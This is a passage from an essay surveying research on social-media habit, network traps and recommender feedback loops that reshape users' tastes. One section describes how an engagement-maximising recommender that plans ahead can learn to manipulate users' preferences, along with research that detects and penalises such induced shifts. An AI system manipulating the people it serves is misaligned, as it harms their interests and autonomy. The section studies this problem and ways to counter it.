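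*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes the phone-limit experiment that Brown cites, which involved about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered some participants the limits and paid others $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The paid group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than the control group's.

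About a fifth of the reduction continued after the reason for it had ended, which suggests that using these apps creates some of the later demand for them. This is evidence about condition 1, though not quite in the form Hayek discussed. Because several companies run these apps, the result does not show that any one of them determines what people want. It fits better with Galbraith's complaint about what producers do as a group. Allcott and colleagues add that a habit is not harmful in itself, since people may be learning to get more out of something.

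To separate habit from lack of self-control, the researchers fitted an economic model to both parts of the experiment. They estimated that participants would use social media 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. In a survey before the experiment, about 42 percent did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones.

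These estimates come from volunteers recruited through Facebook ads during the pandemic. Weighting the sample to resemble the country's population raises the estimated effect of self-control problems. The experiment also predates the spread of short-video feeds to most platforms, which may have worsened those problems.

Courts have begun to consider how far design is to blame. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of such lawsuits to reach trial. Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. Someone planning next week would keep a feature that makes an app more enjoyable, but not one that only makes it harder to put down.

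A person can also use an app deliberately and still wish it did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. To give the students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that they would later draw a price at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. Then they changed what the other students at the same university would be doing.

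| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others receive the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

In a study of TikTok and Instagram by Bursztyn and colleagues, about 90 percent of users wanted to be paid to quit an app while others stayed on it. But 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have preferred that their campus not have the app at all. Users who preferred a world without an app most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out, a reason given by 76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. By comparison, only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without a maps app.

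Lack of self-control does not explain this well. If all of Dev's friends spend the evening on Instagram, an evening away from it is worth less to him, and his reflective self may sensibly choose to join them. In the two-selves model, $W$ has fallen. A company can therefore increase demand by making life worse for non-users, without improving its product. Charging money would not reveal the problem, because these students might willingly pay for an app they would also pay to be rid of. Other people's example here draws a person towards the supplier, which is the reverse of the effect Hayek expected.

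The number of users who want these apps gone is less certain. In the experiment, 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on it, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some of them may have wanted a month's break from it with their friends. More Instagram users preferred a world without the app (57 percent) than put a negative value on it. College students may also fear missing out more than older people do.

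### Whether rivals close the gap

Hayek relied on competition to limit what any supplier could do. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, modelled how competition affects recommenders. In their model, a company can show mainstream content, which all users are equally likely to enjoy, or niche content, which suits some users and not others. The company learns about a user's niche tastes only by showing niche content, so exploring makes users somewhat less satisfied now but improves later recommendations.

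Suppose a user likes 70 percent of mainstream videos, 80 percent of videos from the right niche and 20 percent from the wrong one. A company that cares only about the next video will risk a niche when it is at least 83 percent sure of having the right one. By Cao and colleagues' formula, a fairly patient monopolist, with a discount rate (a measure of impatience) of 0.6, will risk it at 58 percent. If there are two companies and the user's discount rate is 3, both will wait until they are 73 percent sure, because an impatient user who gets a bad video goes to the rival. Competition reduces exploration in this case, but increases it when users are more patient than the companies.

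In this model, competition makes companies serve the user's time preference instead of their own, and they make the best possible recommendations for the user. This result supports Hayek's position, but it depends on users staying around and remembering how each company has treated them. In an earlier model by Aridor and others, users come once and cannot see anyone else's experience. According to Cao and colleagues, both companies then stop planning ahead altogether.

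Cao and colleagues also assume that a company earns money exactly when the user likes something, which removes the gap that Kleinberg and colleagues studied. The user in their model has one self and one degree of patience. If a real user's impulsive self decides when to switch apps, competition could push companies to cater to that self's impatience.

A company may also ration good recommendations because its income comes from sellers. Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff (2026), in *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation*, consider a shopping site that takes a share of its sellers' profits and decides which offers each buyer sees. In their model, niche goods are better but each suits only some buyers, while mass-market goods suit everybody. A buyer who sees one niche offer that suits her pays a high price for it. If she sees two that suit her, the sellers undercut each other,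 so she gains and the site earns less.

If a buyer sees $\lambda$ suitable niche offers on average, the chance that she sees exactly one is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, which is highest when $\lambda = 1$. The site therefore shows her about one suitable niche offer on average and fills the remaining space with mass-market goods. Better search technology lets her look through more listings, but almost all the extra listings are for mass-market goods.

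Cai and colleagues applied this to Amazon, with 20 listings per search and a 24 percent chance that a niche listing suits the buyer. Showing only niche goods would be best for buyers, who would see nearly five suitable ones on average. In the model, the site instead shows about four niche listings and sixteen mass-market ones, so buyers see about one suitable niche good. Their chance of seeing at least two suitable niche goods falls from 95 percent to 26 percent. Buyers lose 63 percent of the possible benefit, and a similar calculation for Google gives 44 percent. These two loss figures are illustrative, because nobody has data on how much better the niche goods are and Cai and colleagues had to assume a figure. The site in the model narrows what buyers see, but their tastes stay the same.

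The calculation also assumes that buyers cannot leave, which a liberal can fairly object to. When Cai and colleagues let buyers leave, the site shows more niche goods, and the distortion disappears if buyers are responsive enough. Buyers do not get the same effect by searching harder, because the site fills their extra attention with mass-market goods.

Being able to leave for a rival could also protect Dev. If there is only one app, the company can take away nearly all his considered benefit before he quits. Kleinberg and colleagues do not model a rival, but adding one to the example strengthens the liberal case. If a second app offers equally good videos with a 50 percent chance of a hook, Dev gains 9 there and only 1 on the first app. His reflective self will open the second app, and the first company will have to make its app less moreish to win him back.

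For this to work, Dev has to predict how each app will affect him and decide on reflection whether to open it. Allcott and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated their future use, and more than 70 percent said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. Dev's friends may also have to switch apps with him. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that more platforms alone would free people who stay on one for fear of missing out.

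A liberal can add that most people still gain a great deal from social media. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse in the United States costs about $20 billion a year. This is far less than the $50 billion to $300 billion in benefits that, according to estimates they cite, a single platform can give its users. But estimates of these benefits usually assume that other people keep using the platform. On that assumption, TikTok was worth $55 a month to students who would have paid to remove it from their campus.

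The reply is stronger for subscriptions. Cai and colleagues expect Spotify to distort its recommendations less than Amazon does, because most of its money comes from listeners it has to attract and keep. People can also think more carefully about renewing a subscription than about letting the next song play, at least when they remember to decide. McCord and Koralus suggest asking whether a product would survive if its users fully understood it and could easily switch. A subscription service that people would miss after a month away would probably pass this test, even if its staff look at listening time every day.

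Companies also sell protection against other companies' apps, as Sugden would expect. One Sec and ScreenZen make users wait briefly before an app opens, which gives the temptation time to fade. Some of Bursztyn's team founded Nomo, a company that organises time away from social media for groups, so nobody has to leave alone. These tools mainly help people who already know they have a problem.

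## How a recommender and a user's interests can reinforce each other

Kleinberg and colleagues kept Dev's tastes fixed, so in their model he can watch for twice as long without coming to like anything new. A model in which the feed changes his tastes also needs a rule for how each video alters what he will want next. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2019, which differ on whether repetition makes a person keener, bored or hostile. All of this work is mathematics and simulation, so it shows what would happen if people followed a given rule, but not whether they do.

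### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in each item as a number. The higher the number, the more likely she is to click on the item when the system shows it to her. In their simulations, a click typically raises the number by a small amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Her interest in items the system does not show her does not change.

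A simplified version needs only arithmetic. Let her interest in a genre be the click probability $p$ itself, and let the step be 0.05. She clicks with probability $p$ and ignores the genre with probability $1-p$, so the average change at each showing is

$$0.05p - 0.05(1-p) = 0.1(p-0.5)$$

The distance from 0.5 therefore grows by a tenth with each showing, and by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, over ten showings. On average, a genre that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.76, and one that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.37.

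If each showing also bores her a little and lowers $p$ by a further 0.02, the average change becomes $0.1(p-0.7)$, so the dividing line between growth and decline rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Starting interest | After ten showings, no boredom | After ten showings, with boredom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 (the maximum) | 0.83 |

The genre that starts at 0.60 grows in one column and fades in the other. If boredom lowered her interest by 0.05 per showing, the threshold for growth would be 1, and all her interests would fade with repetition. Whether the loop narrows her interests depends on how strong they are at the start and how quickly she gets bored.

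Luck matters too. Without boredom, there is an 18 percent chance that she ignores the first two showings of the genre that starts at 0.60. That lowers the genre to 0.50, where it is as likely to rise as to fall. Two listeners who start with identical tastes could end up with very different ones because one was busy cooking when the first songs came on.

### What speeds the loop up and what slows it

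Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved by comparing her current interest in each item, $\mu_t(a)$, with her original interest, $\mu_0(a)$:

$$\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_a \left(\mu_t(a)-\mu_0(a)\right)^2}$$

They call her interests strongly degenerate if this distance is certain to grow towards infinity, and weakly degenerate if it is certain to exceed any given limit eventually, even if it sometimes shrinks. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only a level above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest be limited in size, and that interest that is already very high or very low keep a steady average drift further in that direction.

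Weak degeneracy is easy to satisfy. Even an interest that usually returns to the middle qualifies if it keeps changing at random, because an extremely long run of changes in one direction will eventually occur. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people mean by a self-reinforcing loop. Neither is the same as narrowing, because on this measure a listener who comes to love five genres and loses interest in none has moved as far as one who comes to hate five.

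In the main simulation, five kinds of recommender each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. All but the random one soon concentrated on five items, which also became the user's strongest interests. Interests changed fastest when the system had information on which items would build interest most quickly, and next fastest when it had perfect information on the user's current interests. They changed more slowly under the two systems that had to learn by exploring, and slowest under the random one. Engineers normally want accuracy, but it speeds up the loop because an accurate system shows the user few items they would ignore.

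A small amount of exploration can have the same effect. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the perfectly informed system, the user's interests moved faster, because the system happened to recommend items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the movement. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studied a recommender that treats tastes as fixed while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. It found that a system that mostly exploits what it has already learned can polarise its users' preferences.

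Random recommendations still move interests in both directions in this model. A system that shows only favourites doesn't change the interests it neglects. In the worked example, interest in the genre at 0.45 falls to 0.37 only if the system keeps offering it. A varied feed could therefore weaken a taste that a narrow feed might have preserved by never serving it.

The best remedy that Jiang and colleagues found was to combine continuous exploration with a growing supply of items. In a fixed pool, an endless series of recommendations must repeat at least one item endlessly. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows any one item. Under the perfectly informed system, a growing pool slowed the change in the user's interests but did not stop it, because the system kept returning to the same favourites. The remedy also relies on treating items as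 independent, so a new techno track counts as a new item even if it sounds like many earlier ones. Nobody can invent genres as fast as musicians release tracks.

### Tastes that turn towards the item on offer

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's tastes as an arrow of length 1, $p_t$, and each item as another, $q_t$. The directions stand for attributes such as genre or theme. The product $p_t \cdot q_t$ is the person's affinity for the item, which is positive for things they like and negative for things they dislike. After each item the taste arrow moves, and the model then rescales it to length 1:

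$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1}\rVert}$$

Here $\eta$ measures how impressionable the person is. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, and they move further when the feeling is stronger.

Their main result concerns a system that recommends the same item over and over. If the person likes it even slightly at the start, their tastes converge on it. If they dislike it slightly, their tastes converge on its exact opposite. When $\eta$ is constant, the angle $\theta$ between taste and item follows a simple rule:

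$$\tan\theta_t = \frac{\tan\theta_0}{(1+\eta)^t}$$

Suppose Carla starts 80 degrees from bluegrass, which is a very faint liking, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten songs, the angle falls to 65 degrees and her affinity rises from 0.17 to 0.42. After thirty songs, the angle is 18 degrees and her affinity is 0.95. If she had started at 100 degrees, the same thirty songs would have left her disliking bluegrass as strongly as she likes it in the first case.

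This means a recommender only has to find something Carla does not dislike and keep recommending it, rather than find what she likes best. Over a long period, its average rating will approach that of a system that searched the whole catalogue for her. The company therefore cannot tell from high ratings at the end whether the recommender discovered her taste or created it.

If there are fewer items than users, people with slightly different tastes end up clustered around whichever item was nearest to their original tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. There may be many clusters, with variety lost within each one, whereas polarisation splits the whole population into opposing camps.

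They also designed a recommender that leaves tastes nearly unchanged. It picks items at random from a mix weighted so that their effects on the person's taste balance out around the original taste. For someone whose taste lies midway between folk and jazz, this could mean playing both equally often. The method needs a rich enough catalogue, a user who becomes less impressionable over time, and knowledge of the original taste, which the system can learn only by showing items that alter it.

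A recommender like this would also prevent refinement. Frank Knight thought people want better wants, and a music teacher who didn't change any pupil's taste would be a poor one. The model can represent little of what a good teacher does anyway. At exactly 90 degrees, Carla's affinity is zero and nothing she hears changes her taste, so she can't come to like something she was indifferent to. Samsun Knight has modelled that process separately.

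### Familiarity, surprise and boredom

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues argue that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have measured, and they give formulas for three of them. In each formula, $\pi_t$ is the person's preference vector, $v_t$ is the item, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect, between 0 and 1.

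Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(v_t-\pi_t)$$

Conditioning moves people towards things that turn out better than they expected and away from things that turn out worse:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,|s_t|\,\left(\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t-\pi_t\right)$$

The surprise $s_t$ is positive when the current rating is above a weighted average of past ratings, in which recent ones count for more. (The printed formula for surprise subtracts the other way round, contrary to the description in the text.)

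Hedonic adaptation returns people to a personal baseline $\bar\pi$, whatever the system shows them:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(\bar\pi-\pi_t)$$

The differences are easiest to see when a person dislikes something. Suppose a service keeps playing opera to Ben, who can't stand it. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, he comes to loathe it. Under mere exposure, he ends up fond of it, and under hedonic adaptation, he drifts back to his usual opinion. Under conditioning, the result depends on what he expected. If he expected something dreadful and heard a tolerable aria, he could start to like opera. A designer who picks the wrong rule could be wrong even about whether Ben will like opera more or less.

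There is some evidence that repeated exposure can change how much people like something. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of invented products, in which each additional exposure to a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain was only 0.03 points. Repetition can also reduce enjoyment. In another study, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These experiments lasted from seconds to days, so they provide little evidence about the effects of using an app for years.

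In simulations that combined mere exposure with a system that always picks the top-scoring item, the user's preferences moved toward one repeated item. Conditioning produced cycles in which pleasant surprises built up an enthusiasm until the user came to expect them. A slight disappointment then made the enthusiasm collapse, and eventually the user became enthusiastic about something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and treat them as a prediction to test on a real platform.

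Curmei and colleagues also criticise Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest, which nobody has. This is partly a matter of scale, since Jiang and colleagues show that their results still hold if interest has a maximum and degeneracy means approaching it. More seriously, Curmei and colleagues doubt that real people end up almost always choosing one type of content, and this objection applies even if interest has a maximum.

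One of their simulations shows that diversity scores can be misleading. They built a recommender that offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved, so it keeps pushing the user around the catalogue. With users who respond to mere exposure, it beat a standard method on both engagement and the variety of consumption, but it achieved that variety because it was designed to change what the person likes.

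Boredom can produce variety without changing tastes. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let enjoyment of an item fall with repetition and recover with rest. Leaving out random noise, the satiation level $s$ and the enjoyment $r$ are

$$s_t=\gamma\,(s_{t-1}+u_{t-1}), \qquad r_t=b-\lambda s_t$$

where $u$ is 1 if the item was on in that round and 0 if not, $b$ is the enjoyment of a fresh item, $\lambda$ is how much satiation spoils it, and $\gamma$ is now the share of satiation that persists. Take a song with $b=10$, $\lambda=4$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Played repeatedly, it gives 10, then 8, 7 and 6.5. The next play would give 6.25, but after one round's rest it would give 8.1.

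Leqi and colleagues proved that when a user likes all items equally and tires of them at the same rate, the best policy is to rotate through them. A system that always picks what the user would enjoy most at that moment does this automatically. So even a short-sighted system can benefit from offering variety, provided it tracks how tired the user is of each item.

The recommender may not need much variety, however. With the numbers above, one song on repeat settles at 6 points per play, two in rotation give 8.7, three give 9.4 and four give 9.7, so a fifth would add little. Because $b$ never changes, a long rest fully restores the song's appeal. The boredom in the earlier example was permanent, which makes it a change in taste. A company would have trouble telling temporary boredom from a change in taste unless it stopped recommending the song for a while.

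### Why a system might gain by changing the user

A recommender that maximises only the next response can change people by accident, but one that plans ahead may learn to change them because doing so increases the total response. Suppose Dev has 100 videos left to watch this month. He watches a documentary for five minutes on average and a gossip video for three, but after twenty gossip videos he would watch each further one for eight. Documentaries alone would bring in 500 minutes. Gossip alone would bring in 700, with 60 from the first twenty videos and 640 from the rest. A system that looks one video ahead would never start recommending gossip, because Dev would watch a documentary for longer, but one trained to maximise the month's total would recommend gossip from the start.

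This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the system has a long-term target and some way to learn that users who get a certain sequence of videos later watch more. The sequence works only if Dev sits through the twenty dull videos, so a good rival app could make it not worth showing.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) generalises the problem. The standard framework for sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function, which scores every outcome. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, one for each state the person's preferences might be in. The same evening of gossip can then score badly by Dev's first-week preferences and well by his fourth-week ones. The paper shows that in this setting, existing methods of training AI to follow human preferences can give a system an incentive to influence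 the person in questionable ways.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to detect such a system before its release. The researchers first train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and an assumed choice rule turns those estimates into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network to bring these predictions closer to the real choices. The researchers then use the network to simulate users' responses to the new recommender, one choice at a time, and predict the preferences the recommender would induce.

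Next they compare these predictions with two baselines they consider safe, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. They score the chosen items by the induced preferences and by each baseline, and treat a large gap between the scores as a warning sign. Finally, they train the recommender to choose items that score well by all three standards.

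They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The figures below show total engagement over a simulated session, evaluated using three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Next choice only | Long-term | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
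| Those a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-term system were the most engaged, but with things their earlier selves would have considered worthless. The penalty reversed this but lowered measured engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though a company might disagree. When they trained the systems on the learned model of users instead of the true one, the reduction was smaller, about 14 percent.

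Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. Their simulated users behaved more predictably in two regions of the space of preferences, so a system could raise engagement by moving them there. The users also followed an economic theory in which people partly choose convenient preferences. Curmei and colleagues object that the paper does not discuss whether this theory is relevant to recommenders. The experiment shows that a planning system will exploit an opportunity to manipulate users, but it does not show how often real platforms provide one.

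The method also depends on the rule it assumes for how people choose. If Dev watches more gossip because he is tired and acting on impulse, a rule that doesn't separate impulses from considered preferences would make this look like a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up when the assumed rule was moderately wrong, but with real users they couldn't check the estimates against known true preferences.

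### The choice of baseline

An induced shift has to be measured against a baseline, and neither baseline is satisfactory. Using initial preferences penalises all learning, including learning the user would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not want a system that tries to keep people as they are.

The random feed stands in for how people would change if they could take in everything available and decide freely, which nobody can observe. But a random feed also influences people. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, it moved users in the opposite direction from the engagement-trained systems. In the simulations of mere exposure by Curmei and colleagues, random items pushed users' preferences in conflicting directions and left them weak. A random feed also reflects the catalogue, so if four fifths of a music library is pop, a "natural" listener hears mostly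 pop. People without a recommender don't get a random feed. They are influenced by friends, radio stations and shops, as Hayek assumed.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A recommender may cause a change that the user welcomes, and analyzing causes cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so much cooking uses them. A system that gradually changed this taste would depart from both baselines but give the person what they wanted.

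Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should learn people's preferences about their preferences, for example by telling a user that it has inferred a love of 1970s musicals and asking whether that is right. It could also warn people how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn of violence. The system would still have to predict those changes, as Carroll and colleagues try to do, because people can't consent to an effect it has not foreseen. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might first change what users want to prefer, and then have their approval for everything that follows.

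### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Recent simulations start from real records and then model the choices of artificial users. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping by 1,021 Amazon customers and of listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm. For each purchase or play, a simulated user takes a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses alone. The recommender retrains every month. The researchers tested eight recommender algorithms and adoption rates from 0 to 100 percent.

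The 2026 paper measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes everything in their history equally often and approaches 1 when one item dominates. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), also reported that the loop increases individual diversity among Amazon shoppers. But when the team followed each simulation month by month, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, so the 2026 paper calls the apparent increase illusory.

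That goes too far, because the adoption rates included zero, and a recommender cannot cause a decline that occurs when nobody follows its recommendations. Isolating its effect requires comparing users who follow recommendations with users who don't at the same date. On Last.fm, that comparison favours the users who follow them.

The measure itself may account for some of the decline. Suppose that each month a shopper buys coffee and one product she has never bought before. After one month her Gini coefficient is 0, because she has bought two things once each. If the counts accumulate, as the definition suggests, it is 0.42 after a year, although her habits haven't changed.

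When simulated users choose for themselves, 40 percent of their options are items popular with everyone, 40 percent are things they have often chosen before, and 20 percent are new to them. The model therefore reinforces habits and popularity before any recommender acts. It also has no separate variable for taste, so its results concern only consumption.

Aggregate diversity depended heavily on the algorithm and the market. For Amazon, going from no adoption to full adoption of one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient for all purchases together from 0.71 to 0.95, leaving purchases severely concentrated on popular products. The changes were much smaller for Last.fm, where an algorithm that recommends items similar to a user's past choices led some listeners to obscure artists.

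In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate shoppers. Each simulated shopper had a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history and chose one product from a list of five in each of 15 rounds. About 4,900 shopped for office products and 19,400 for toys. The recommender retrained after every round.

The range of product categories on the lists narrowed in most cases, but generally less under generative recommenders, which represent each product as a short series of codes and produce the codes one at a time, as a language model produces words. By the last round, the average overlap between two office customers' lists was 22 percent under the conventional system with the most overlap and 6 percent under the generative system with the least. In the toy market, one generative system kept the variety of detailed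 categories about 50 percent above its starting level.

These figures describe exposure, and the rules of the simulation bias them towards narrowing. A simulated customer must choose one of the five products even if she dislikes them all, and the recommender trains on that choice as evidence of what she wants. She also can't search for products, get suggestions from friends or go to another shop.

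## Acquired tastes and the time they take to form

Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, if Carla is indifferent to a piece of music on first hearing, she will always be indifferent to it. Real people often come to enjoy things they were indifferent to at first, such as olives, opera or long Russian novels. Of all the ways wants change, this comes closest to refinement. But it requires someone to offer the thing again after a poor first response, which a system that ranks by predicted response is unlikely to do.

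### Experience as capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used the term "consumption capital" for past experience that raises later enjoyment. In their account, a listener produces music appreciation $M$ from listening time $t$ and a stock of musical capital $S$. The stock in period $j$ depends on earlier appreciation and on education, $E$:

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

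An hour of listening yields more appreciation to someone who has already listened to more music. Stigler and Becker concluded that the experienced listener's tastes have not changed, and that she has only become better at producing the appreciation she always wanted. But if a preference is a disposition to choose, someone who used to skip bluegrass and now picks it has a new preference. Stigler and Becker's account is still useful because it treats an acquired taste as partly a skill.

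Stigler and Becker contrasted beneficial addiction, such as to music, with harmful addiction, in which consumption reduces the capacity for later enjoyment. A heroin user gets less euphoria from each dose and may take more heroin while enjoying it less. Time spent on music can also rise with experience, so growing use alone doesn't show which kind of addiction someone has. Stigler and Becker suggested using prices to tell the two apart, since a price rise should reduce use of a beneficially addictive good much more than use of a harmful one. A free feed has no price to raise, but paying people to stay away, as Allcott and colleagues did, is similar to charging them for use.

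Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, added a rule for how the stock changes. Leaving out money that people spend on changing it directly, the rule is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S$$

where $c$ is current consumption and $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. If past consumption makes present consumption attractive enough, there is a tipping point. A person who starts below it gradually gives up, and a person who starts above it consumes more and more. A few early hearings could therefore decide whether someone becomes a devotee or loses interest.

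Both theories assume that people foresee what practice will do for them and practice accordingly. That assumption fits Frank Knight's claim that people want better wants, but it doesn't fit someone who doesn't know the taste can be acquired, which was Mill's worry about the uncultivated. Becker and Murphy also found that people who care little about the future consume less of the things that become more rewarding with practice. When a recommender picks most of what a person hears, the weight it gives to her future enjoyment matters as well as the weight she gives it.

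### Where familiarity stops helping

Psychologists describe an inverted U, in which liking grows with familiarity up to a point and then falls, as when someone overplays a favourite song. *Atonal Music*, a review of why people enjoy music without a key, explains the rise partly through expectation. A listener who replays a difficult piece learns to predict some moments while others still surprise her. As she hears more pieces, she also learns what to expect of the style.

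Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, used two months of streaming logs to test whether interest in a track rises and then falls with repeated plays. They studied 124 new tracks and 125,000 users who had each encountered at least one of the tracks 40 times, and counted a play as a sign of interest if it lasted 30 seconds. Interest peaked at about the twelfth play. Interest in 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew, only declined.

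The chance that a user listened to a song for 30 seconds rose only slightly, from 78.8 percent on the first play to 79.5 percent on the twelfth, then fell to 74.8 percent on the fortieth. These figures come from a fitted formula that matches the data only roughly, and most of the users were already fans of the artists. The sample also excluded anyone who gave up on a song before 40 plays, so it can't show how often people fail to acquire a taste.

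Other evidence on the curve is mixed. According to Sguerra and colleagues, Montoya and others reviewed 268 curves from 81 articles and found an inverted U overall but the opposite shape for sounds. Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 music studies and counted 50 as compatible with the inverted U, but their test was generous because a study that found only a rise or only a fall could count as one side of the curve.

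Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, played people 40 pieces 28 times each over about four weeks, and liking rose throughout. If liking does peak with repetition, the peak can come late. Liking rose for simple pieces as well as complex ones, so repetition may make people fonder of music without teaching them to hear anything new in it. A rise in liking is therefore not enough on its own to show that a taste has been refined.

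### Samsun Knight's model

In 2026, Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, published a model of recommendation that includes the inverted U, in which people's enjoyment rises and then falls with familiarity. In the model, a curator (a person or an algorithm) chooses what people hear to maximise engagement. Knight summarises the model in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

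A small example with two genres shows how this works. The mechanism is his, but the formulas and numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. Ben's familiarity with a genre is $F$, and his enjoyment of a listening session is $u$:

$$F_{n+1} = 0.95F_n + c_n, \qquad u_n = 2 + 1.2F_n - 0.05F_n^2$$

Here $c_n$ is 1 if session $n$ plays the genre and 0 if not. The 2 is the underlying quality of both genres. Enjoyment peaks at a familiarity of 12. The service has played Ben techno in every session for years, so his familiarity with it has settled at 20 and each session scores 6. He has never heard fado, a Portuguese style of song.

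| Session of fado in a row | Fado's score | Techno's score under constant play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 6 |

If a service stops testing after three sessions, fado averages 3.1 against 6 for techno, and the service drops fado. Three more sessions would have put fado ahead. A service that added up all the scores would have to wait until the twelfth session, because the dull early sessions lower fado's total.

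Samsun Knight calls this error myopia. A service could have both formulas exactly right and still never play fado if it planned only one session ahead. He thinks real platforms have this problem because their tests usually run for weeks or months, while people take years or decades to learn and tire of genres. How much this matters depends on how fast people learn. An ordinary test would show fado overtaking techno if Ben's sessions were a day apart, since that would happen within a week, but not if each step in the table took six months.

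A platform can also mistake engagement for a measure of fixed quality. Going by the log in the example, techno would seem about twice as good as fado, but they are equally good, and Ben is just tired of techno and new to fado. When techno returns after the three-session test, it scores 7.9 because Ben has had a rest from it, then slides back towards 6. A system that assumes fixed quality would treat the 7.9 as random variation and average it out.

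From then on, the system correctly predicts that techno will score 6 every time. It has no data showing that alternating the two genres would give Ben about 8.9 per session. Samsun Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform's predictions can be arbitrarily accurate as long as its behaviour stays the same, but that behaviour prevents it from collecting the data that would prove it wrong. The degenerate loops of Jiang and colleagues depend on growing interest, but this one can continue while the user gets steadily more bored.

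*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) gives further results from the model, which Samsun Knight checked with 1,000 simulation runs. When the curator mistakes engagement for quality, its rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. It can also get stuck in a pattern called straddling, in which it plays a good item until people tire of it and a poor item just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never learns that resting the good item would restore its appeal.

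### Why errors can help
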